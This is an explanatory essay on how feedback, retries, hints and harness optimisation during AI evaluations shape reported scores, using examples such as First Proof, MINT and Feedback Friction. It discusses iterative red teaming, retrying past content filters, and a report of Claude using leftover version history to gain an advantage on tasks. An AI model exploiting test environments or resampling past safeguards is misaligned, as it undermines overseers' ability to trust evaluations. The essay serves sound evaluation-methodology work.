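# How Feedback During an Evaluation Turns Testing an AI Model into Coaching It

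## How feedback during a test can coach the model

To evaluate an AI model, a tester gives it a set of tasks, a person or a program grades the outputs, and the score is the share of successes. In a computer security task, for example, the model may have to find a hidden string of text, called a flag, on a practice machine. If the model submits the wrong string, the test software replies that the answer is incorrect. The model then searches again and submits the right string, and the log records a pass, meaning that the model can find the flag.

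Such a test is an option in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and takes one line of code to set up. UK AISI's *Tutorial* builds a flag-finding test in which the model may submit up to three times. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the manual page for the option, the software runs the task's own scorer on each submission and lets the model continue if the answer is wrong. The default is a single attempt. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* explains that the tester can also write the message that follows a wrong answer, or supply a function that composes it from the conversation and the scores. The feedback can therefore range from the word "incorrect" to a tailored hint.

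Allowing several attempts is reasonable because some real work allows them too. UK AISI gives the example of an engineer fixing a bug, who can try repeatedly while tests show whether each attempt succeeded. But a reader may mistake a pass for evidence that the model finds the flag alone on its first attempt. The first-attempt score is the share of tasks the model solves before any feedback, starting each task in a fresh context. The assisted score is the share it solves with a stated amount and kind of feedback. The tester decides which score the evaluation should estimate (its estimand), but a "pass" in the log without further detail is compatible with either.

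In an evaluation, a feedback loop is any arrangement in which the result of one test step changes what the model, the attacker or the tester does in the next. This definition is somewhat wider than the glossary entry in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers outputs that return to a system as inputs. Evaluations need the wider definition because the tester's own decisions are often part of the loop.

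Every loop of this sort has a judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats a grading model as part of the measuring instrument. Once the judge's verdict goes back to the model, the instrument is affecting what it measures. The tester also places a harness around the model during a test, made up of prompts, tools and control code. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, a test of an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) measures the harness and model together. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs the tasks and collects the grades, so published reports need to use the word carefully.

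### What the context does to an answer

A language model generates an answer by drawing from a probability distribution over possible texts, and the distribution depends on everything the model has in front of it:

p(answer | task, context)

The vertical bar means "given". The model's weights, the numbers set by training, determine the function p. The tester supplies what is to the right of the bar. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour caused by the text it is given, without any change to its weights.

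Learning from worked examples in a prompt is a narrow case of adapting to context. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) describes the model's prediction for a new question as a draw from a distribution conditioned on example questions, their answers, and the new question. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) place this within a much larger family of adaptation, which includes following instructions. Responding to a message that the last answer was wrong also belongs to this larger family. The message changes the distribution from which the model's next answer is drawn, even though it doesn't include a correct example.

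*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a notation for repeated attempts that applies directly to tests. Cₜ is the context at attempt t. It contains attempts 1 to t−1 and the reward each earned, converted to text by a fixed rule that might copy the attempts in full or summarise them. C₁ is empty. The model draws its answer from p(answer | task, Cₜ), so its behaviour can change with t while its weights stay fixed.

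The score at turn t is therefore the average of p(correct | task, Cₜ) over the tasks, so it measures the model together with the context Cₜ. A tester who writes more detailed error messages may get a different score from the same weights. Controlled experiments are needed to determine how much models use the content of the feedback, rather than just the presence of earlier attempts.

In a teaching example from UK AISI's Inspect tutorial, a model is asked for the capital of Australia and can request a hint. The hint is "It is not Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C", and the scorer grades the answer that follows by the same rule as an unaided one. Over a set of such questions, the accuracy figure would combine unaided results, which estimate p(correct | question), with hinted results, which estimate p(correct | question, hint), as if they measured the same thing.

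A model can also receive context that the tester didn't intend to provide. Anthropic describes internal tests in which its model Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by examining the version history left by earlier trials. A true first attempt therefore needs a clean machine as well as a new conversation.

### Three loops and what each one improves

Corrective feedback improves the model's next answer. In the programming benchmark described in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, the model attempts each of 225 exercises, sees the errors from the unit tests if it fails, and tries once more. The primary metric is the pass rate after the second attempt. The feedback is more detailed in *DrawingBench* (2025), where models draw by issuing mouse actions. It includes the current score, descriptions of specific errors, the criteria the drawing failed to meet, and advice on how to improve.

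The source of the feedback matters as much as its length. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, pair a "student" model with a "teacher" model that has the reference solution or the results of hidden tests. The teacher may be the same model as the student, with this information as its only advantage. It gives oracle feedback, which is feedback from someone or something that knows the correct answer. Many real users could not give such feedback, because they came to the model for the answer. Evaluations of customer service and similar work often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human. Its replies can help the tested model a lot or very little, depending on what the simulated user's instructions contain.

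Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly, such as a wording that gets it to explain how to build a weapon. In iterative red teaming, the attacker, who may be a person or another model, sends an input, reads the reply, and uses it to improve the next input. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge decides that an attack worked within a stated number of attempts. If every attempt opens a new conversation, only the attacker adapts, because the earlier attempts are not in the model's context. In a single long conversation, the model adapts too, because its context includes the attacker's earlier messages and its own replies.

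Adaptive selection changes which questions, harness or result the tester keeps, without altering individual answers. One form, adaptive test selection, chooses each next question based on the answers so far, mainly to save money. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) compared it with other methods for a data-analysis agent whose developers have to re-test it as it evolves. The aim is a precise estimate from few questions. Because a model that does well may receive harder questions, the plain percentage of correct answers loses its usual meaning, and the scoring has to account for the difference in difficulty.

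When the tester selects among harnesses, the feedback loop directly optimizes the score. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), one AI system edits the harness around another, requests a score, and edits again until it names a final version. The agent in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) writes its own internal benchmark and keeps a new version of its product only if its self-assigned grade rises. In the simplest case, which needs no software, a tester runs the same evaluation five times and publishes the best run.

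### Learning and selection

Two processes can raise a score in these loops. In learning, the model's behaviour changes, so p(correct | task, Cₜ) is higher than p(correct | task, C₁). In selection, its behaviour stays the same, and the reported score is the best of several outcomes.

Extra attempts can raise a model's score as much as useful feedback does. Suppose a model solves each task with probability 0.2, independently on every attempt, and gains nothing from feedback. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent. A second model also starts at 0.2, but an error message raises its chance on the second attempt to 0.36. Its chance of solving a task within two attempts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.64, also 48.8 per cent. The final figure alone therefore doesn't show whether feedback helped. The standard remedy is equal-budget resampling, a control in which the model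 gets the same number of independent attempts and no feedback.

The first quantity is usually labeled pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@1 normally suggests success on the first try, but *MURPHY* (2025), which trains models to revise their code, also uses it for a test that allows revision. In its default multi-turn test, the model writes a program, sees the results of the visible tests, and revises twice before hidden tests grade the final program. The "1" refers to the number of final programs. The paper states the number of rounds, but a reader who copies the score into a comparison table can leave that number out.

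The rule for ending a test also affects how to interpret its results. Klissarov and colleagues plot cumulative accuracy, the percentage of problems that the student has solved within a given number of turns. Because a problem leaves the loop as soon as the student solves it, the curve can only rise or stay level, even if the feedback is useless or makes a nearly correct answer worse. A rising curve alone therefore doesn't show that the student is learning.

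A technical setting can also introduce selection unnoticed. Inspect has an option that resubmits a request when a content filter blocks the reply because, according to UK AISI, some requests lie close to the filter's decision boundary. This is helpful in a test of programming skill, but in a test of how often the model refuses, it would remove what the test is meant to measure. If the tries are independent, a request that gets through 30 per cent of the time on one try gets through about 76 per cent of the time with three retries.

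The same logic applies to successive versions of a harness as to repeated attempts at a task. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) argues that an optimizer with a large enough search budget and a fixed, finite set of tasks can find versions that raise the measured score but don't improve performance on other tasks, or make it worse. The paper relates this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. The model's weights stay the same throughout, but the harness may have improved the whole system or only fit the quirks of those particular tasks. The score that guided the search is poor evidence of which happened.

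### Scores that come out too high or too low

Feedback can bias a model's score upward or downward, depending on the feedback loop and on what the reader takes the score to mean.

The easiest example to construct is one in which feedback raises a model's capability score. A model that knows nothing about a question with four options guesses right 25 per cent of the time. If the software reports each miss and the model avoids options it has already tried, it finds the answer within two attempts half of the time, and always within four. The feedback has supplied the knowledge that the test was meant to detect.

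Feedback can also lower a model's score. If a simulated user misreads its own instructions and objects to a correct answer, the model may give way and change it, and the judge then grades the changed answer. *TurnWise* (2026) can detect whether earlier turns help or hurt because it compares a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. The earlier turns helped if the conversational reply has a win rate above 50 per cent, and hurt if the rate is lower.

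Giving too little help also lowers capability estimates, and in safety work this is often the greater worry, because a tester who bans all retries and tools could miss a danger that a patient criminal would find. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance, and UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as a guard against underestimating what models can do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for AI developers as requiring signatories to match their level of elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers.

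Safety estimates can also err in both directions. If one in a hundred rewordings of a forbidden request draws a harmful answer, a red team that tries 200 independent rewordings has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. That figure is right for a determined attacker with 200 tries, but a reader who takes it as the chance that a typical request draws a harmful answer will think the model far less safe than it is. If the developer then trains the model to refuse those 200 wordings and runs the list again, the success rate drops to zero. The model now looks safer than it is, because no attacker has yet had the chance to adapt to the new refusals.

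### Practice tasks and sealed tasks

Good elicitation is itself a feedback loop, since the tester looks at failures and changes the harness. The tester therefore needs a development set of tasks to use freely for tuning, and a sealed test set of tasks to score once, after finalizing everything else.

Ursekar and colleagues enforce the division with software that splits the tasks into three parts. The optimizer sees the inputs, the outcome of each case and a full trace for the development tasks, but only an overall score for the validation tasks, which are used to choose between candidate harnesses. It may request up to 100 evaluations on each of these two parts. It cannot access the test tasks, which a server runs only after the optimizer has named its final candidate. The server runs each test case three times and averages the results. These repeated runs don't coach the system, because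 nobody changes anything between them.

Human testers need a rule for when a model fails a sealed task for a reason they could fix. Guidance from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, distinguishes spurious failures from real ones. Testers may correct spurious failures even at test time, by patching the run or by fixing the underlying problem and rerunning the task. They should make a good-faith effort to fix real failures on the development set, but leave any that still occur in the test uncorrected. The result therefore depends heavily on who decides that a failure is spurious, and whether they decide before or after seeing how that decision would affect the score.

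A sealed test set protects against selection across tasks and versions, but it doesn't affect what happens within a single task. If the harness allows three submissions and reports each miss, the model's score is still assisted, even if the test is perfectly sealed.

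## Deciding what the score is meant to describe

A company that wants a model to run overnight without supervision and a mathematician who wants a research assistant may consult the same benchmark, but they need different numbers. The company needs to know how often the model succeeds without correction. The mathematician will read the output, object to a weak step and ask again, so they need to know how well the model does with that kind of feedback. The designer of an evaluation therefore has to decide what the score should estimate before writing any tasks, because that decision determines which feedback the test may contain.

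*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) makes the deliberately weak conjecture that AI tools will soon accomplish some research-level tasks "at some expense, and with some level of human supervision", with some success rate and some level of correctness. To test this, an evaluator has to replace each "some" with a value.

### Six estimands and the decisions they serve

The unaided first attempt matters when work is delegated to a model and nobody will check each result before it takes effect. The first-attempt score estimates the average of pᵢ, the model's chance of solving task i on an unaided first attempt. The test must not give the model any outside information about whether its answer is right. It may let the system check its own work, for example by running code it has written, because the system will also do that in use. The designer therefore has to define what counts as part of the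 system. If a harness has one model criticise another model's draft, the criticism is internal, and the test measures the first-attempt score of the harness rather than of either model alone.

Success within k attempts is the right quantity to estimate for a user who can try several times and recognise a good result. For independent attempts, it is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ across tasks, which the first-attempt score alone does not determine. A score of 20 per cent rises to about 49 per cent over three attempts if every task has the same pᵢ of 0.2, as in the earlier example. It stays at 20 per cent if the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to run each task several times without passing feedback from one attempt to the next.

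*TLAPS-Bench* (2026), in which models write machine-checked proofs about the designs of software systems, reports the share of tasks that pass in at least one of three independent runs. The paper says this is to accommodate randomness. Averaging the three runs would also accommodate randomness, but it would estimate the first-attempt score. The higher best-of-three figure is useful here because the proof checker identifies the successful run. Where only an expert can judge the results, the user would have three documents to read and no indication of which is right.

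The two estimands can differ a good deal for the same model. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set models 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A solution has to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In the results of September 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent, with one attempt and a $300 budget per problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes later attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which brought the number of problems solved at least once to five. The model solved one of the five in all six attempts, and two others in only one attempt out of three. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI published the five solutions but kept the score at 3 per cent because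 the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol. *FrontierMath Erdős* also leaves out a disproof from the benchmark run that cost $405, which had exceeded the $300 limit because the software metered the model at the wrong price.

Measuring how often a model succeeds with a specified kind and amount of help is useful for product and staffing decisions, which may depend on how much a programmer with a test suite will get done using the model. The test may include only the help specified in the claim. That description has to be precise enough for someone else to repeat the test, such as "with up to two rounds of compiler errors" rather than "with feedback".

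A researcher may instead want to know whether a model can learn from help. The estimand is then the score after informative feedback minus the score after an equal chance to retry without it. Oracle feedback is legitimate here because the researcher is testing how the model uses good information, whether or not a user could supply it. The teacher model that Klissarov and colleagues equipped with reference solutions suits this purpose, but would not suit a test of unaided problem solving.

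Typical behaviour is an average over ordinary use, such as how often a model refuses a harmless request. A company needs to measure it to predict what its customers will see. The test may give the model the replies customers would write, including vague and mistaken objections, in realistic proportions. The tasks also have to come from the population that the score is meant to describe. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) evaluates models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures for this reason. Adamczewski and Bloom call the successes that a company chooses to announce "a numerator without a denominator", because they don't show how many problems the model attempted.

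For some safety decisions, the score should describe the worst behaviour a tester can find with a stated search effort, rather than an average, because one harmful answer in ten thousand may be enough to matter. Testers have to report the effort with the score, since no finite search establishes the true worst case and a model that resists single attacks may fail against repeated ones. The attacker in the test may use everything a real attacker would see. Tests that try to elicit dangerous capabilities have a similar aim.

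### Would the information exist in use?

A designer can ask whether the information in each message, hint or score that enters the test would also exist in the use the final score is meant to predict.

Compiler errors are usually available outside an evaluation too, because a compiler reports the same kind of error on code that nobody has seen before. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), AI agents shorten Lean proofs using the compiler's exact feedback on their work, and anyone shortening a proof outside the benchmark would have the same compiler. Oracle feedback is usually unavailable outside an evaluation, because few users have the answer key.

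The form of the feedback doesn't show whether it would be available in real use. A failed unit test looks the same to the model whether a programmer wrote the test before starting work or a benchmark designer derived it from the finished solution, but the designer's test may contain details that a real project would lack. Even the word "incorrect" is more than many users could supply. If the software offers another try only after a wrong answer, the offer reveals that the answer was wrong, however neutral the wording.

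The task material can also give the system information about the answer. First Proof, a series of tests of AI on unpublished research mathematics, prints a statement by each problem's contributor alongside the problem. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a team that later ran its own system on ten of these problems and removed the statements from the input so that the system would not see the intended answer. A mathematician with an open question would have no such statement to give the system.

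Attackers differ in whether they can test what a model gives them. Someone who asks for malicious code can run it and see whether it works, but someone who asks for instructions they have no means of testing gets no such feedback. An evaluation that gives the attacking software the judge's score after every try may overstate what the second person could achieve.

### How far the argument from real use goes

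The best argument for tests with a lot of feedback is that real use is interactive. People correct models, paste in error messages and ask for another version. A test that forbids this describes a situation few users are in, and it can misrank a model that writes weaker first drafts but repairs them well. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) accepted part of this argument in *First Proof*. They allowed internet searches to bring the test closer to real conditions, and they expected that a back-and-forth with the models would produce better answers.

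This is a good reason to build interactive tests and publish assisted scores. But it doesn't justify feedback that users would not have, and an assisted score still measures the model and the feedback together. For example, a specialist who sees that a lemma in a proof is false can tell the model to try another approach. An engineer who needs the theorem but can't follow the proof can't give that feedback, so they should expect a lower success rate from the same model.

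Criticism does not always help either. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which one part writes proofs and another criticises them. The system often got stuck repeatedly patching a specific flaw without getting closer to a complete proof.

### First Proof in February 2026

First Proof shows what happens when a test clearly defines what it is meant to measure but does not control the feedback. In early February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems that had come up in their own research. They had proved each result in roughly five pages or less, and they kept the proofs encrypted for about a week. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to know whether AI systems could solve such problems "on their own, without an expert in the loop". In their own trials, they gave each system one attempt at each problem, without replying to its answers or rerunning a query.

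The rules disallowed human mathematical input or prodding, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. But the experiment was informal, and the organisers did not enforce the rules. Anyone could work on the problems with any system and post the results, ideally with a complete transcript.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described how OpenAI had obtained them with what it called limited human supervision. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still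 in training that week. According to the OpenAI researcher James Lee, it solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

All of this would be acceptable in a test of what OpenAI's staff and their model can do together. If the claim is about the model alone, the suggestions about strategy don't represent real use, because a user without mathematical judgement would not know which abandoned approach deserved another try. Choosing the best attempt gives the model no information, but it means the score measures success within k attempts, where k is unstated and a person checks the results. The requests for clarification are harder to classify, because they may only have made correct proofs easier to read, or they may have drawn the model's attention to a gap.

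A newsletter commentary, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, called the human input "strictly against the rules of the project". That may be right, but it leaves open how much the input mattered, since the suggestions could have rescued several proofs or none.

Outsiders had no way to find out. They would have needed runs of the same version of the model without the suggestions, a count of the discarded attempts, and the full logs. OpenAI added an appendix of prompts, but these were patterns and examples meant to simulate its manual interactions. The proofs do not show who proposed the strategy, since a correct argument reads the same either way. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes the general problem that a person may choose the question, design the prompts, guide the exploration and select the final argument, while the AI system generates the text. Lauren Williams,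 one of First Proof's organisers, asked Howlett, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

The scores from this first round are therefore informal tallies. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reported that, as of March 2026, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared correct. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia seemed to have six, though experts disagreed about one of them. Together, the two companies had at least partly solved about eight problems. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' own trials, and outside groups that built networks of models added only one more.

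Howlett suggests that the gap between eight and three may exist because the companies had better unreleased models, better harnesses, or undisclosed human help. A mathematician deciding whether to pay for a public model would draw a different conclusion from each explanation. Google said its system had worked with no human intervention, but First Proof had no procedure for verifying that.

### The second round, June 2026

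In the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each entrant supplied a prompt or a program that called publicly available models. The organisers started a fresh cloud machine for each system, gave the system the ten new problems, and allowed 24 hours with no further interaction. The programs could use the internet to call models and fetch papers, but the organisers restricted access from outside. They published the code, logs and costs. Their comparison of the two rounds lists the autonomy of the AI systems as "not verified" in February and "near-guaranteed" in June.

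They also replaced the informal discussion of answers with formal grading. Thirty mathematicians reviewed anonymised solutions, with two or three assigned to each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error in a proof counted as minor if the reviewer would trust a specialist to fix it and would not need to check the correction.

According to the editors' decisions of 10 June 2026, ProofCouncil, built by a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six of the ten problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) solved five each, and a Princeton harness solved one. Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system.

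ProofCouncil used plenty of feedback. Its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, could consult a "council" of other models when stuck, as Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* explains. This feedback would also be available in real use, because anyone who runs the published code gets the same council. The ten problems cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT alone. The team had tuned the system beforehand on about 30 problems that other mathematicians sent in, according to Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, which was legitimate practice because those tasks were separate from the test. The six solutions show what the whole system did on its first attempt, and are weaker evidence of what its main model can do.

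Even this procedure treated the two systems differently on problem 6. Errors from OpenAI's servers continued past ProofCouncil's time limit, so it submitted nothing. ChatGPT's answer came from a separate retry, and the referees found it essentially flawless. A retry isn't coaching if the first call returned no answer, but a fair comparison would give both systems the same second chance. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed too. The server errors could therefore have lowered the top score from seven to six.

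The June figures aren't directly comparable with February's because the problems were new, their proofs could run to eight pages instead of five, and the graders applied a stricter procedure. The June round also admitted only public models, so it gave reliable results about tools that mathematicians could buy but left out Aletheia and other systems that companies had not released.

AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics since then. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that in the third round, with new problems and again no human input, ProofCouncil solved nine out of ten and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Astra's ten answers cost $36. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions, which is about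 6 per cent of the problems posed. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, so readers still can't tell what guidance the model had for most of these results.

### Matching the claim to the feedback

The table lists the estimand and the feedback that suit each kind of claim. For every claim, the tester also has to state the harness, the budget and the rule for judging success.

| Claim to be made | Estimand | Permitted feedback |
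|---|---|---|
| The system does this work alone | First-attempt score, with a fresh context for each task | None from outside about correctness; the system's own tools and checks |
| One of k tries will succeed | Share of tasks solved at least once in k independent attempts | None between attempts; a checker that users also have may pick the winner |
| People with this kind of help get the work done | Assisted score for a stated kind and number of rounds of help | The stated help only, if it exists in real use |
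| The model learns from correction | Score after informative feedback minus score after an equal chance without it | Oracle feedback, in the informed condition only |
| Ordinary users will see this behaviour at this rate | Average over a representative sample of uses | What ordinary users would send, including their mistakes |
| An attacker with these resources gets no further than this | Worst behaviour found with a stated search effort | Everything such an attacker would see, up to the stated number of attempts |

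## How much help corrective feedback and simulated users give

Telling a model "wrong, try again" can raise its score a great deal without teaching it anything about the subject. Suppose it knows the answers to 40 per cent of a set of four-option questions and guesses at the rest, never choosing the same option twice on a question. On the first attempt it scores 55 per cent, which is the 40 it knows plus a quarter of the other 60. Each further try adds 15 points.

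| Tries allowed | Questions solved | Information in the next "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.42 bits |
| 2 | 70% | 0.58 bits |
| 3 | 85% | 1 bit |
| 4 | 100% | – |

One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The first "wrong" reduces four options to three, which provides log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The three messages together provide two bits, the amount needed to identify one option in four.

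A tester can calculate the same line for any multiple-choice test from the first-attempt score s. If each question has m options, a model that only rules out the options it has already tried will have solved s + (1 − s)(t − 1)/(m − 1) of the questions after t tries. Accuracy that rises with each turn is clear evidence of learning only where it exceeds that line.

The same "wrong" message gives almost no information when there are many possible answers. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the first "wrong" gives a pure guesser 0.0014 bits, and ten guesses per problem would solve 1 per cent of the problems. Ruling out options therefore can't explain a large improvement on such a test. The model may be rechecking its work, or it may only be benefiting from another attempt, and a control condition is needed to tell which.

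More detailed feedback can give the model more information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit on average. A tester who also points to the faulty step in an eight-step solution adds at most three more bits, but these only locate the error, and the model still has to fix it. A written hint has no fixed limit, because a sentence or two can contain the whole solution.

### Gains that depended on the correct label

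Early researchers on self-correction mistook some of this help for the model's own skill. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated experiments in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer, and answers again, for up to two rounds. In the original design, the software compared each answer with the correct label and stopped as soon as they matched. With that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

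When Huang and colleagues removed the labels and left the model to decide whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell instead of rising. GPT-3.5 ended at 74.7 per cent on GSM8K and 41.8 per cent on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent on GSM8K. The models could not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, and on GSM8K GPT-3.5 changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. The labels had prevented correct answers from being changed by ending the loop at the first one.

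Random guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA, where its accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent with the labels. Each question has five options, so a program that kept the model's correct first answers and replaced the wrong ones by picking at random among the remaining options would have reached 87.9 per cent after two more tries. GPT-4 rose from 82.0 to 85.5 per cent with the labels, where the same guessing would have reached 91.0 per cent.

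Huang and colleagues also found that feedback can help by supplying instructions missing from the first prompt. Their example was a task where the model has to write text that includes a list of given concepts. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised scores from 44 to 67 per cent, but its feedback prompt explained the task more fully than its opening prompt did. With the full instructions in the opening prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. A tester who sees a large gain on the second turn should therefore check whether the first prompt left something out.

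These results come from 2023 models. In February 2026, Klissarov and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict a teacher's criticisms, and it could then improve its own drafts without access to the answer. The lasting finding about method is that stopping a loop on the correct label gives the system information, even if no message mentions the label.

MINT, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), reports the gains from tools and from written feedback separately. Twenty models worked on 586 tasks in reasoning, programming and household planning, with up to five turns per task. In the basic condition, a model could run Python code, and a "lazy user" told it at most once that its answer was wrong. In the other condition, GPT-4 also wrote comments on the model's work. Each extra turn with tools added roughly 1 to 8 percentage points, and the written comments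 added 2 to 17 points for nearly all the models.

The separation is useful because programmers always have an interpreter but only sometimes have a patient expert to help them. It is imperfect because models could propose two solutions, but only one when limited to a single turn, so part of the gain credited to tools may come from the second try. Wang and colleagues dropped multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options to limit guessing, but they acknowledge that their metric does not penalise repeated guessing.

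MINT also tested whether more detailed feedback helps more. GPT-3.5 solved 35.9 per cent of the tasks without comments. Labelling its steps good or bad added 2.7 points, and written comments added 15.1. Giving GPT-4 the reference solution made its comments more useful for programming, where the gain rose from 9.6 to 18.4 points, but harmful for household planning, where a gain of 24.6 points became a loss of 9. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 became confused when it compared the model's actions with a reference solution the model was no longer following. A tester therefore can't assume that feedback based on the correct solution gives the highest score a model could reach with help.

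### Teachers who hold the answer

In their student and teacher experiment, Klissarov and colleagues told the teacher, which had the solution, to explain each error without revealing it. They ran the experiment with three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on four difficult problem sets, covering applied mathematics, visual puzzles, competitive programming and general reasoning.

Accuracy rose over the turns, but all the models left many problems unsolved. GPT-5 generally gained more from the conversation than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on the applied mathematics problems, where their first-attempt scores were almost equal. The contrast was sharper among three ways of training the small model Gemma 3 12B on mathematics. All three raised its first-attempt score by similar amounts, but only practice in conversations with a teacher gave it a lead that grew with every turn. First-attempt and assisted scores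 therefore don't predict each other, and two models with the same first-attempt score can have quite different assisted scores.

To check whether the teacher gave the answers away, Klissarov and colleagues searched each of its messages for the text of the answer and had a language model judge whether the message revealed the solution. The two checks flagged 0.3 per cent of cases on average. That is far too few to explain the differences between models, and it is good evidence that the teachers followed the instruction.

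It is much weaker evidence that the students worked the answers out for themselves. In one published conversation, the student has to approximate the solution of a differential equation. The teacher first says that the solution can change sharply at both ends of the interval, and then that the term −2y should not be in the student's equation. The student's third answer is correct. Neither message contains the answer, so a search for revealed answers would flag neither, but the second tells the student which term to delete.

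On a multiple-choice question with four options, a hint that rules out two wrong ones supplies one bit of information and doubles a guesser's chance of being right from 25 to 50 per cent. A judge who is asked whether the hint reveals the answer can still truthfully say no. If every question on a test came with such a hint, a model that knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70 per cent on its first try instead of 55.

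Such hints are common enough to matter. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) examined 222 comments that a language model had written for learners. None stated the correct answer outright, but 29 (about 13 per cent) hinted at it. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) used a broader definition of a leak than Klissarov and colleagues, counting any confidential information that trivially helped the student. It found leaks in up to 5 per cent of replies, with the lowest rates when the teacher had seen neither the answer nor the solution. The three percentages come from different tasks and models, so their ratio means little, but they suggest that the measured rate depends heavily on what the checker is told to look for.

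Such hints are still appropriate in a test of how well a model learns from correction, but a tester who uses them shouldn't report the result as if the model had needed only encouragement.

### Good feedback that models fail to use

Detailed feedback can also help surprisingly little. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several of Meta's Llama models, up to ten tries at each problem from nine tests. They compared three levels of feedback. At the lowest level, the model saw only the sentence "The answer is wrong!" At the middle level, the model saw the correct answer, and the worked solution if there was one, and wrote feedback for its own next attempt. At the highest level, a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the feedback from the same material.

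A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in full in the feedback, but left the intermediate steps. If the answer were 42, the filter would mask "42" but leave an instruction to multiply 6 by 7. In some cases the feedback was therefore close to a full solution, which makes the remaining failures more striking.

More detailed feedback helped. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent with the best feedback, 26.7 points (eight problems) more than with the bare verdict. But every model levelled off below the score that Jiang and colleagues estimated it would reach if it used all the feedback it received. On the AIME, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points short. Jiang and colleagues also had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten tries. It classified between 63 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the test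 and the version of Claude, as failures to take up clear and accurate feedback.

The models were also poor at guessing. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, has four options per question, so a program that eliminates each option it is told is wrong will score 100 per cent within four tries. Maverick reached only about 86 per cent in ten tries when told just whether each answer was right. Jiang and colleagues report that models often kept choosing the same one or two options despite repeatedly being told they were wrong. Sampling more varied answers and discarding those already tried improved the scores, though not to the estimated ceiling.

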